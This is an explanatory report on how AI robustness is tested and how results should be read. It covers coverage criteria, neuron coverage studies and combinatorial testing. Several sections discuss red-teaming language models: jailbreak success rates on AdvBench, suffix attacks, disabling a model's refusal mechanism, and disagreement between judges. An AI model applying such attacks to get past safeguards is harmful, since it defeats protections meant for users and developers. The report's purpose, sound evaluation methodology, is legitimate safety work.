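# Robustness testing of AI models: how much testing is enough, and how to report and read the results

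## What a robustness test is and what it can claim

Robustness testing means giving an AI model unusual, damaged or hostile inputs and checking whether it still behaves acceptably. Developers do it before releasing a model, and buyers and regulators then read the results, usually as a single percentage.

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) starts from the software glossary of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which defines robustness as the degree to which a system works correctly under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found a broader definition in several international AI standards, in which a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". No one can test every circumstance, so a usable definition has to name a range. In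 this report, robustness means how far a model keeps behaving acceptably under a stated range of changed, unusual or hostile inputs.

Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a subtraction:

r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

E(S) is the probability that the system S gives the right answer, and δ(S) is the same system after some disturbance. If a classifier labels 95% of clear photographs correctly and 80% of foggy ones, r, the drop in accuracy, is 15 percentage points. A smaller r means a more robust system, so a classifier that is right half the time on both clear and foggy photographs counts as perfectly robust, with an r of zero. Reports should therefore give the undisturbed accuracy alongside r.

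### Three kinds of robustness

A phone's speech recogniser may be trained mostly on adult voices and then used by children, whose recordings are clear but differ from the training data. This is a natural change in the data, which researchers call dataset shift or domain change. An adult talking over a crackling line is an example of random corruption, which also includes blurred images, dirty lenses and transmission errors. An attacker, by contrast, deliberately makes a very small change to a recording, chosen so that the recogniser writes down a different sentence. Such an input is usually called an adversarial example. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) lists speech, images and text among the inputs on which researchers have made such attacks work.

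The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, as Wang and colleagues describe it, groups noise and dataset shift under "corruption robustness", which it treats as a safety matter, and handles attacks separately as a security matter. Separating all three is still useful because testers gather the evidence for each differently. To test for shift, they need real data from the new population, such as recordings of children. To test for corruption, they can add noise to recordings they already have and average the results. For attacks, the average matters little, since the attacker chooses the input and needs only one that works. An unsuccessful search proves little for the same reason, and Marijan and Gotlieb note that failing to find adversarial examples does not show that there are none.

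With language models, the hostile input is mostly text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and red teaming is the organised attempt to find such prompts. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved.

### The parts of a test

Wang and colleagues give a small example that shows all the parts of a robustness test. A model correctly labels a photograph as a car. A tester rotates the photograph by up to 5 degrees and checks whether the label is still "car". The parts are a model in a particular configuration (its version and settings), an input (the photograph), a permitted change (rotation of up to 5 degrees), a judge (here a simple comparison of two labels), a score (the share of photographs that pass) and a claim (whatever someone writes based on the score).

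In symbols, a model F is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if for every changed input x′

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ → F(x) = F(x′)

where ‖x − x′‖ is a measure of how far the changed input lies from the original. The important word is "every". Testers try a handful of angles. One failure refutes the claim, while a hundred passes leave all the other angles open. The condition also demands the same answer rather than the right one, so a model that outputs "toaster" at every angle meets it perfectly well, which is why the example has to start from a correct label.

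No useful classifier can meet the condition at every point. A classifier that distinguishes "car" from "van" has a boundary between the two, and a tiny change to an input right beside that boundary is enough to change its label. Wang and colleagues take this argument from Leino and colleagues. The claim "the model is robust" is therefore false of every useful classifier when it doesn't specify the inputs and the range of changes.

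A robustness test of a language model has the same parts, but they are less precisely defined. The input might be a harmful request, and the permitted change might be a rewording, a string of odd characters at the end, or a long conversation leading up to the request. The judge is a person, a keyword rule or a second model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's laboratory, argues that a harm rate therefore depends on the whole test and is not a property of the model itself. Besides the model, the rate depends on the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has.

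A robustness result also depends on the model's settings. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's test of its A.X K2 language model against 224 Korean adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time in non-thinking mode, and more often when the model wrote out extended reasoning before its answer. The 12.1% rate therefore applies only to non-thinking mode, not to the model in general.

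Customers rarely use a bare model. They use a system that combines the model with the developer's instructions, filters, connected tools and stored data. Marijan and Gotlieb observe that machine-learning researchers mostly use "testing" to mean estimating a model's accuracy on held-out data, while for software testers it includes how a component behaves alongside the rest of the system. According to Wang and colleagues, most work on robustness stays at the level of the model. The rest of the system can make it more or less robust than the model alone. A filter may catch an answer that the bare model would have given, but a connected mailbox gives hostile text a new way in. Zhang and colleagues add problems such as lost data and delayed calls, which a test on stored data cannot reproduce.

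### Coverage and adequacy in software testing

Software engineers have asked how much testing is enough for half a century. Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but not their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart replied in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) with a proof that tests can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing them is both reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if all test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, and valid if, for every error, some test set that satisfies it would expose that error. According to Zhu, Hall and May in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, researchers soon established that no computable rule has both properties, and the field turned to practical approximations.

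These approximations are adequacy criteria. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) defines an adequacy criterion as a set of rules for determining whether sufficient testing has taken place. In practice, testers use it as a stopping rule. The simplest is statement coverage, under which testers may stop once their tests have run every statement of the program at least once.

For example, a ticket machine's program might set the fare to 4 and then change it to 2 if the passenger is under 12. A single test with a ten-year-old runs every statement, which gives 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage, a stricter criterion, also requires a passenger for whom the condition is false, so the tester adds a forty-year-old. The two tests together reach 100% on both criteria. But if the operator's fare table also gives twelve-year-olds the half fare, the machine overcharges them,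 and neither test reveals the error.

Zhu and colleagues write a criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. It returns either true or false, or a number between 0 and 1. If it returns a number, someone has to choose a threshold. Pezzè and Young (2007) distinguish the two versions in their teaching material: a test suite either satisfies a criterion or does not, while coverage is the fraction of the criterion's obligations that the suite meets. They warn that coverage is "only a proxy for thoroughness or adequacy". It is a weak proxy because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the measurement does not depend on whether the program's outputs were correct, so a suite can reach 100% on a machine that prints the wrong fare every time.

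Coverage is the share of some defined set of things (statements, branches, weather conditions, categories of harm) that the tests reached. Adequacy is whether the tests are enough to support a particular claim. The two ticket tests have 100% coverage, and they are adequate for the claim that the program finishes without crashing on either branch, but not for the claim that every passenger pays the right fare.

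The older literature often used the percentage itself as the degree of adequacy. But Zhu and colleagues' function includes the specification s, so even then a test set could be adequate only relative to a specification.

### Code that always runs in full

A test can run nearly all of a neural network's code and still exercise little of its behaviour. A programmer wrote the ticket machine's rule about age as a line of code, which a test either reaches or misses. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and it does much the same for every input. Training sets the numbers that let the network tell a car from a face.

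*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage and unit activation in fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. For most of the networks, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. Ten inputs did so for all fifteen, but activated at most 34% of the units in any network. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, then steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. An ordinary measure of line coverage would already have reached 100% after the first photograph.

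Code coverage is still useful for AI software, which has plenty of conventional code around the network, but it doesn't show when the learned part has been tested enough. When Zhang and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning testing in a 2019 table, they put "unknown" in the row for adequacy criteria. Researchers had by then proposed several criteria based on the network's internals, but none was as well established as statement or branch coverage is for ordinary programs.

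### Knowing the right answer

Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle. A ticket machine's fare table is one, but many machine-learning systems have no oracle because people build them to answer questions whose answers they don't have. They can pay annotators to label test inputs, but that is slow and expensive, and experts disagree.

Testers have two main ways to find errors without knowing the correct output. One is to check a relation between outputs. Someone who does not know the sine of x can still check that a program returns the same value for x and for π − x, and a mismatch proves an error. Similarly, a self-driving car's steering angle should hardly change when a tester adds rain to the picture. The other way is to run several systems on the same input and investigate disagreements, as Pei and colleagues did with driving networks. Marijan and Gotlieb point out that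 this second method can miss mistakes that the systems share.

Most robustness tests depend on the first method, whether or not the tester says so. For example, a tester who allows a 5-degree rotation assumes that the rotation doesn't change the right answer. That assumption is safe for images of cars, but it fails for a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees, which looks like a 9.

When a model produces open-ended text, it is harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. In one of its examples, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would find none and count the attack as successful,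 while a person may well decide that the joke could not hurt anyone. Which judgment is right depends on what the tester set out to measure, and many of the papers never stated this.

### A clean result on 520 prompts

Suppose a developer sends a language model 520 harmful requests in English, one at a time, and reports that the model gave no harmful answer. The number comes from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests that was the most reused set in the papers Wan and colleagues reviewed. A clean result is a test run like this one, in which nobody observed a failure.

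The result fully supports only the claim that this model, on this occasion, gave no answer that this judge counted as harmful. Kaur names three conditions for using a test to draw conclusions about deployment: the sample must be large enough, the prompts must represent what people will send, and a pass must reflect something general about the model rather than familiarity with the test. By Kaur's arithmetic, 520 roughly independent prompts are a large enough sample for a claim about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but far too small for harms that occur once in a hundred thousand. The last condition is hard to confirm for a list that has been public since 2023, because a developer may have trained on it, knowingly or not.

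The developer's sentence leaves at least five questions open.

- Under which conditions did the model pass? Single English requests are a narrow slice of use. In the Korean set for A.X K2, 78% of the prompts were conversations of several turns, with a median of six messages and a maximum of 78.
- How strong was the attack? Wan and colleagues ran the 520 AdvBench requests against two open models. When a search algorithm added a string of characters to each request, a human annotator counted 4.2% and 5.0% of the attacks as successful. When the researchers instead disabled the models' internal mechanism for refusing, all eight automated judges put the success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than for the added strings.
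- How many tries did each request get? The same input can produce different outputs on consecutive runs, and an attacker whom the model refuses once can ask again.
- Who judged the answers? On the same 520 responses from one of those models, one automated judge reported a success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%. The judge with the lower figure had missed 16 of the 26 responses that the annotator had marked as successes, so a zero may partly measure the judge.
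- Which configuration did the developer test? If a filter stood between the model and the tester, the clean result belongs to the two together, and a customer who buys access to the model without the filter has no test result at all.

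## Coverage measured inside the network

Running all of a network's code reveals little about which learned behaviour a test has exercised, so researchers looked for something else inside the network to count. Pei and colleagues chose neurons. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines the numbers it receives and passes on one number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold:

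NC(T, t) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of test inputs, t is the threshold, out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and N is the set of all neurons. The formula in the 2017 paper mistakenly has "for all x" instead of "for at least one x", and some later papers repeat the error. In the paper's text and algorithm, a neuron counts if at least one input activates it.

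The reasoning is that a neuron with a low activation has little influence on the next layer, so if its activation stays low in every test, any behaviour that depends on it remains untested, like a line of code that no test runs.

### Full coverage from three easy pictures

Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that tells cars from faces and might take a clown's red nose for part of a car. An even smaller version shows what neuron coverage misses. Suppose the network has four neurons, which respond to wheels, the colour red, eyes and noses. (Neurons in real networks seldom have such tidy roles.)

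| Picture | Wheels | Red | Eyes | Nose | Network's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver car from the side | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | car |
| Red car from the front | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | car |
| Portrait | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | face |
| Clown with a red nose | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | car (wrong) |

With a threshold of 0.5, the silver car brings coverage to 25%, the red car to 50% and the portrait to 100%. All three labels are correct, and a tester who uses coverage as a stopping rule would stop here. The clown, which the network gets wrong, activates only two neurons, both already counted, so testing it would not have raised coverage. The mistake occurs when "red" and "nose" are active together, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately.

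The score also depends on the threshold. At 0.75, the portrait no longer activates the "nose" neuron, so the same three pictures score 75%. For real networks, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured neuron coverage on Llama-2, a language model from Meta, with one fixed set of test texts. Coverage was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. On BERT, an older and smaller language model from Google, the figures were 100%, 99.9% and 83.0%. No theory determines which threshold is right.

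### What the later criteria repair

Neuron coverage is coarse, since one activation above the threshold settles a neuron for good. DeepGauge, a set of criteria by Ma and colleagues, makes it finer. For each neuron, the tester records the lowest and highest activation on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections. K-multisection coverage is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

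KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

If each neuron in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 10, the three pictures can reach at most three of a neuron's ten sections. Their score drops from 100% to at most 30%, which gives the tester a reason to keep testing.

Boundary coverage measures whether tests push neurons outside the range of values seen in training, which sections inside that range cannot capture. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its training minimum and one above its training maximum, and the score is the share of these regions that at least one test reaches. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper region. DeepGauge also defines top-k coverage, which needs no threshold and counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one input.

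All of these treat neurons one at a time. DeepCover, which *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) summarises, measures how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. It is based on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that aviation authorities expect the most critical flight software to meet. Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a ticket machine gives half fare to anyone who is under 12 or holds a student card, the tester needs one pair of passengers who differ only in age group and another pair who differ only in whether they hold a card, and the two passengers in each pair must pay different fares.

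DeepCover treats a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. In its sign-sign version, the tests cover a pair of neurons a and b if they include two inputs between which b changes sign and a is the only neuron in its layer that does. For example, two photos of a clown, one with a red nose and one with a white nose, might cover the pair formed by a "red" neuron and the output. But in a layer of thousands of neurons, two ordinary inputs will almost never differ in the sign of just one. The tester also has to compare every input with every other, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 inputs. Ren and colleagues left the criterion out of their experiments because of the computation it requires.

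Kim and colleagues proposed surprise adequacy, which compares a test input with the training data. The tester records the activations that the input produces and measures how unusual they are, either by estimating how likely such a pattern is given the training data or by measuring its distance from the training patterns. Unlike plain neuron coverage, this gives each input its own score. A picture of a clown should score as surprising if the training set has few red noses. A picture of random static should too, but testing on static doesn't show how the model handles clowns.

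The criterion of Yuan and colleagues, called NLC, measures how the activations in a layer spread out and vary together over the whole test set. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the tester calculates the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer, which shows how far the two rise and fall together, and adds up the absolute values:

NLC = sum over layers of Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

NLC has no threshold to choose, and combinations of neurons affect the score. But the score is not a percentage, and more testing can lower it, because inputs close to the average reduce the variance. When Ren and colleagues added three different sets of adversarial texts to the Llama-2 tests, NLC fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. A variant ignores any input that would lower the score, but its result then depends on the order of the inputs.

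### Does higher coverage go with better networks or better tests?

Each of these criteria is based on the assumption that tests with higher coverage find more faults, or that testing and retraining a network with them makes it more robust. Three studies of image networks checked this assumption in different ways.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares coverage and robustness across 100 networks. The researchers trained 25 networks on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They produced the other 75 by attacking each network with three methods and retraining it separately on each method's adversarial examples. For every network they calculated eight measures of coverage, two of robustness and fifteen of how well attacks and defences worked. One of the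 robustness measures estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter its label. They checked whether the measures ranked the networks in a similar order. Coverage and robustness showed only limited correlation, and the researchers concluded that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness. The robustness measures are estimates, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

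Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, studied the test sets instead. They took two standard attack algorithms and added a term that penalises uneven activation within a layer, so that the search for adversarial images also activated neurons that were otherwise inactive. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images, for eight networks. They then examined how three properties of a test set changed as its neuron coverage rose.

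| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (share of attacks that succeed) | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's output labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage tended to come with fewer defects and less realistic pictures. The third row concerns output bias. If a network labels nearly all the generated images "frog", the tests exercise little of what it can do. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some labels are associated with higher neuron coverage from the start, so a search for higher coverage tends to produce images that get those labels.

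The result in the first row is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence against measuring the coverage of tests chosen for other reasons. An attack algorithm that pursues coverage as well as errors has to balance two goals, so it is unsurprising if it finds fewer errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues make a similar distinction, warning against making coverage the objective without calling it useless.

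Yan and colleagues tested networks with DeepHunter, a tool that rotates, blurs or otherwise alters images at random and uses coverage to decide which altered images to keep. They retrained the networks on growing sets of these images and found that quality did not rise along with coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* with an additional dataset of satellite images and a larger network, and got the same result.

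Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own. They collected altered images that a network misclassified, sorted them by whether they raised coverage or left it unchanged, and retrained networks on one group or the other. Because both groups consisted of failures, the comparison isolates what coverage adds. If coverage identifies the more valuable tests, the images that raised it should produce better networks. On eleven measures of quality, the researchers found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really equivalent, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) The result doesn't rule out a difference, and two of the p-values were fairly close to the usual limit.

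Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter with gradient-based attacks, which use the network's weights to work out which pixel changes do the most damage. The attacks caused significantly more misclassifications (p < 0.001), so they are a better choice than coverage for a tester who only wants to find failures.

### Novelty and error

These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, the DeepGauge researchers found that adding adversarial examples to a test set tends to raise its coverage, which looks like evidence that coverage tracks failures.

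Coverage increases with unfamiliar activity in the network, whether or not the answer is wrong. Attack algorithms alter inputs in ways that seldom occur in the training data, which can push neurons into ranges that ordinary inputs don't reach. Boundary coverage counts these cases, so it rises. Failures rise with it because the attacker kept only the inputs that fooled the network.

Ren and colleagues separated the two with a control group. They took 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, one of adversarial texts, whose alterations changed the model's answer, and one with similar alterations that didn't. In their example, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Its answer changes when "medicine" is misspelled as "medicwne", but not when "How" is misspelled as "Htow".

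If coverage detected errors, the adversarial texts should have raised it much more than the harmless ones. On models with an architecture like Llama-2's, the harmless texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the adversarial texts by 22.1. On T5, a Google model with a different architecture, the harmless texts raised it slightly more, by 20.8 points against 19.9. Averaged over all the criteria and model types, the adversarial texts raised coverage by about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage is related to errors, but far too weakly to be useful for finding them.

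Natural failures often don't even produce unusual activations. A network may mistake a clearly photographed van for a car while its activations stay ordinary, because the two kinds of vehicle look alike and the network has learned the boundary between them badly. The photograph adds little coverage, so a tester who selects inputs by coverage would pass over it. This part of the explanation is an inference from how the criteria work, since all the experiments above used altered images or texts.

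### The case for coverage as a search tool

Defenders of coverage can accept most of this criticism and still find coverage useful for generating tests. Pei and colleagues wrote that high neuron coverage by itself may not produce many errors, and their tool sought both high coverage and inputs on which several networks disagreed. It found thousands of errors, and retraining on the inputs it generated improved accuracy by up to 3%.

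Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage helps a search find texts that change a classifier's answer. They first generated 10,000 texts by random alteration, and 1,589 of them changed the answer. In the guided searches, they kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it further. Plain neuron coverage made almost no difference, with 1,604 changed answers. Boundary coverage raised the number to 1,815, and a combination of three criteria raised it to 2,045, 29% more than the random search. The guidance took roughly 265 seconds of extra computing time. Each search generated the same number of texts, but the random search ran for less time, so it might have closed some of the gap with those extra seconds.

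Yang and colleagues also found evidence in favour of coverage. When they retrained networks on the failures that gradient-based attacks had found, accuracy got worse on test images from DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool (p = 0.024). DeepHunter had therefore found failures that the stronger attacks did not help to repair. It's unclear how much of this is due to coverage, because DeepHunter also alters images in its own way. Yang and colleagues tested part of that explanation by restricting DeepHunter to changes such as brightness and noise, and retraining still did not repair the failures.

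Coverage can also help rank test sets by diversity. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a small sample. The coverage scores put the sets in the expected order of diversity in 44 of 56 comparisons. They also gave the expected order in 30 of 33 comparisons of how evenly the tests were spread over the correct labels. A tester who can label only a few hundred inputs could use such a ranking to avoid picking near-duplicates, although input diversity can also be measured without looking inside the network.

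### Criteria for large language models

Large language models pose two further problems for coverage. Several criteria need a record of every neuron's range over the training data, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters and impossible for outsiders who have neither the data nor the weights. The tester must also decide what counts as a neuron and how to combine its activations across the words of a text. Ren and colleagues averaged the activations, which gives a stable figure but can hide a strong response to a single word.

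*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) examined coverage under jailbreak attacks. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five neuron-level criteria on three open models of about seven billion parameters each. Neuron coverage was already 99% to 100% with a plain set of harmful requests, so it could hardly rise further. The stricter criteria had room to rise, but adding harmless prompts raised coverage more on average than adding successful jailbreaks did. On the SorryBench benchmark, harmless prompts raised the five scores by an average of 21.6% relative to the plain set, while successful jailbreaks raised them by 9.6%. On a second benchmark, the increases were 43.3% and 12.9%, respectively. Choosing safety tests by these scores would therefore favor harmless prompts over working attacks.

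Wei and colleagues propose covering concepts related to safety instead of neurons. Their method, RACC, has three steps.

1. The tester runs about 100 harmful prompts through the model and records the activations in its middle layers. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept.
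2. For every prompt in the test set, the tester measures how strongly the activations point along each direction.
3. Six criteria turn these measurements into coverage scores. The simplest is the share of directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold. Others count pairs of directions that are active together, which is the kind of combination that neuron coverage missed in the clown picture.

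This mostly fixes the problem with harmless prompts, which raised the average RACC score on SorryBench by only 0.8%. Scores also rose when a set of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two.

The evidence that RACC recognises good tests is weaker. On SorryBench, adding successful jailbreaks raised the six scores by an average of 7.7%, while adding more plain harmful requests raised them by 5.8%. Much of the increase therefore comes from having more harmful prompts of any kind. The calibration prompts also limit what RACC can cover. If none of the 100 prompts involves financial fraud, for example, RACC may have no direction for it, and a test set without any fraud prompts could still score 100%.

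More importantly, Wei and colleagues checked their criteria against test sets that they had built to differ in the expected way. Their results show that the scores change in response to jailbreaks and diversity, but not that a model which passes a high-scoring test set will fail less often in use. In the image studies, researchers looked for that link and mostly failed to find it. RACC avoids one of the problems found earlier, confusing safety-relevant activity with activity of any kind, but nobody has yet shown that it avoids the others.

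### What "95% neuron coverage" means

Suppose a supplier reports that its tests achieved 95% neuron coverage. If the report also gives the threshold, the definition of a neuron and any rescaling of the activations, a reader can take this to mean that 95% of the neurons had an activation above that threshold in at least one test. Without those details, the number has no definite meaning, as the range from 37% to 97% on Llama-2 shows.

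Tests with little variety can still reach about 95% coverage. At the 0.25 threshold, Ren and colleagues got 94.9% on Llama-2 from a set that consisted mostly of slightly altered copies of a few texts, and 95.8% from 2,500 texts that all had the same correct label. Coverage of 95% also does not mean that the tests exercised 95% of the model's behaviour, or that the model passed them.

A low coverage figure can be more informative than a high one. On Llama-2 at the strictest threshold, a set of copied texts reached 28%, while a varied set of the same size reached 37%. When two test sets of equal size differ like this on the same model with the same settings, the one with the lower figure is probably more repetitive, and its owner should look at what is missing.

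The developer with a clean result on 520 harmful requests could probably also report neuron coverage close to 100%, since the plain requests in Wei and colleagues' experiments easily reached it. That figure would give a buyer no further reason to expect safe answers, because all 520 requests are single messages in English, however many neurons they activate.

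## Coverage of the conditions of use

The 520 requests look narrow compared with a list of the ways people will use the model. Such a list describes the conditions of use, which are the range of inputs, users, tools and settings in which the system has to work. The car industry calls this range the operational design domain. For one automated car it might be motorways in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 100 km/h, so tests within that domain would not show how the car performs in snow.

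Coverage of the conditions of use depends only on the inputs, so a developer who retrains the model doesn't have to measure it again. Neuron-based scores also depend on the model, so they do have to be measured again. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl give the example of two networks with different activation functions. In one, a neuron's output is always above zero, so a single input can bring neuron coverage close to 100%. The other may work equally well but have much lower neuron coverage on the same tests.

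### Dividing up the inputs

A tester first lists the conditions that might matter and gives each a few values. For the camera of a self-driving car, the weather could be clear, rain, fog or snow, and the light could be day, dusk, night or low sun. Speed is continuous, so the tester has to choose where to divide it into ranges. Each combination of one value per condition is a cell, and the simplest plan is to test at least one input from every cell.

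This plan assumes that all inputs in a cell behave alike. In ordinary software they often do, because similar inputs follow the same path through the code. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) points out that adversarial inputs break this assumption for neural networks. Most testers would put the original photograph and the slightly darker one, on which the driving network steered into a guardrail, in the same cell.

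Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical. Ten conditions with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. But most faults probably don't depend on all ten conditions. A camera that fails in fog at night may do so at any speed and on any road. Testers therefore often aim to cover every combination of values for each set of t conditions, which they call t-way coverage. For t = 2, there are 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions and 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 45 × 16 = 720 pairs to cover.

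Each test drive has a value for all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs of values. If no pair occurred twice, 720 / 45 = 16 drives would cover all 720 pairs.

| Combinations to cover | How many there are | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 4 |
| Pairs | 720 | 16 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 64 |
| Groups of four | 53,760 | 256 |
| All ten conditions | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

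Some overlap is usually unavoidable, so real test sets are larger than these minimums, but a few dozen tests can still cover all 720 pairs. Testers call such a set a covering array. To score a test set D that they did not design this way, they can use the formula in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022):

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in D, and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. The tester can exclude impossible combinations, such as snow at 35 °C, as invalid, but a careless tester can also raise the score by excluding inconvenient ones.

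According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), empirical studies of real software show that testing combinations of two to four inputs can find more than 90% of failures. That figure is for software in general and may be too high for a network whose output depends on thousands of pixels at once.

Suppose a camera overlooks cyclists only on rainy nights. A covering array for pairs includes night with rain, night with a cyclist, and rain with a cyclist. But an array of 30 tests can contain at most 30 of the 64 combinations of those three conditions, so it may well lack a cyclist on a rainy night. Testers therefore usually add random tests to a covering array. However, random tests drawn from the same list don't help with conditions that nobody thought of. If the list has no entry for dirt on the lens, a tester could fill all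 1,048,576 cells with pictures from clean cameras.

A comparison with real use can reveal some of the gaps. *Systematic Training and Testing* describes a second measure, which its developers designed for comparing training data with operating data:

SDCCₜ = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

Set difference combinatorial coverage is the share of the t-way combinations in data set T that do not occur in data set S. A tester can use the records of a working fleet as T and the test set as S. If the fleet encountered 500 of the 720 possible pairs (t = 2) and the test set lacked 60 of those 500, the result is 60 / 500 = 12%. The tester can cover the 60 missing pairs next.

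### Measuring variety without a list

Photographs seldom come with labels for weather or light. A tester can instead measure how much the inputs differ from one another. Aghababaeyan and colleagues pass each image through VGG-16, a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs. It turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, which describe things like shapes and colours. The geometric diversity of a set of images S is then

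G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

where each row of the matrix V holds the features of one image. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With only two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so G = 1. Images at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) span a thin sliver of area 0.1, so G = 0.01. Two identical images give 0, which is why the tester has to remove duplicates first.

To find out whether diverse test sets reveal more faults, the researchers had to decide what counts as one fault. A hundred misread 4s with the same cause are one fault, not a hundred. They grouped the misclassified images by their features, correct labels and wrong labels, which gave 85 to 187 groups per network. To check whether the groups reflected separate causes, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a group. Average accuracy on the rest of that group rose from zero to 67% for one network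 and 69% for the other, compared with 28% and 30% on other groups. The groups therefore correspond roughly to separate causes.

The researchers then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's diversity with the number of fault groups it reached. Across four pairings of a network with a dataset, the rank correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. For plain neuron coverage they ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. (A value of 1 means that the two measures put the test sets in the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

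The researchers used the same features to measure diversity and to form the groups, so diverse sets might reach more groups of any kind. They tested this with two networks and found that sets spread over more groups of ordinary images did not reach more fault groups. Still, a correlation of 0.3 is modest, and in preliminary experiments diversity had no significant correlation with the share of misclassified images. Diversity looks more useful than neuron coverage for deciding which images to label, but it can't show that testing is complete, because it has no natural maximum.

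Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, supplied a maximum by having a neural network learn the list of conditions from the training data. Their variational autoencoder squeezes each image into a few numbers, from which its second half can redraw the image approximately. One number might end up encoding the thickness of a pen stroke, although nobody controls what each number encodes. The tester cuts each of the d numbers into k ranges that hold equal shares of the training data, and coverage is the share of the resulting cells that the tests reach:

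coverage = cells reached / kᵈ

In the experiment, eight numbers, each divided into three ranges, gave 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. Test sets limited to one handwritten digit, such as sevens, covered 14% to 30% of the cells, and a set with all ten digits covered 84%. Neuron coverage was about 73% in every case, so it could not distinguish a set of sevens from one with all ten digits.

Byun and colleagues later used the method to choose tests from large pools of images. On a steering task, the pool came from different journeys than the training data. Of the tests chosen by the finer of the method's two versions, 40% to 65% exposed failures, compared with 16% to 17% of randomly chosen tests. On handwritten digits and small pictures of objects, the method did no better than random choice. Choosing the inputs on which a network's predictions were least certain exposed more failures on all three tasks.

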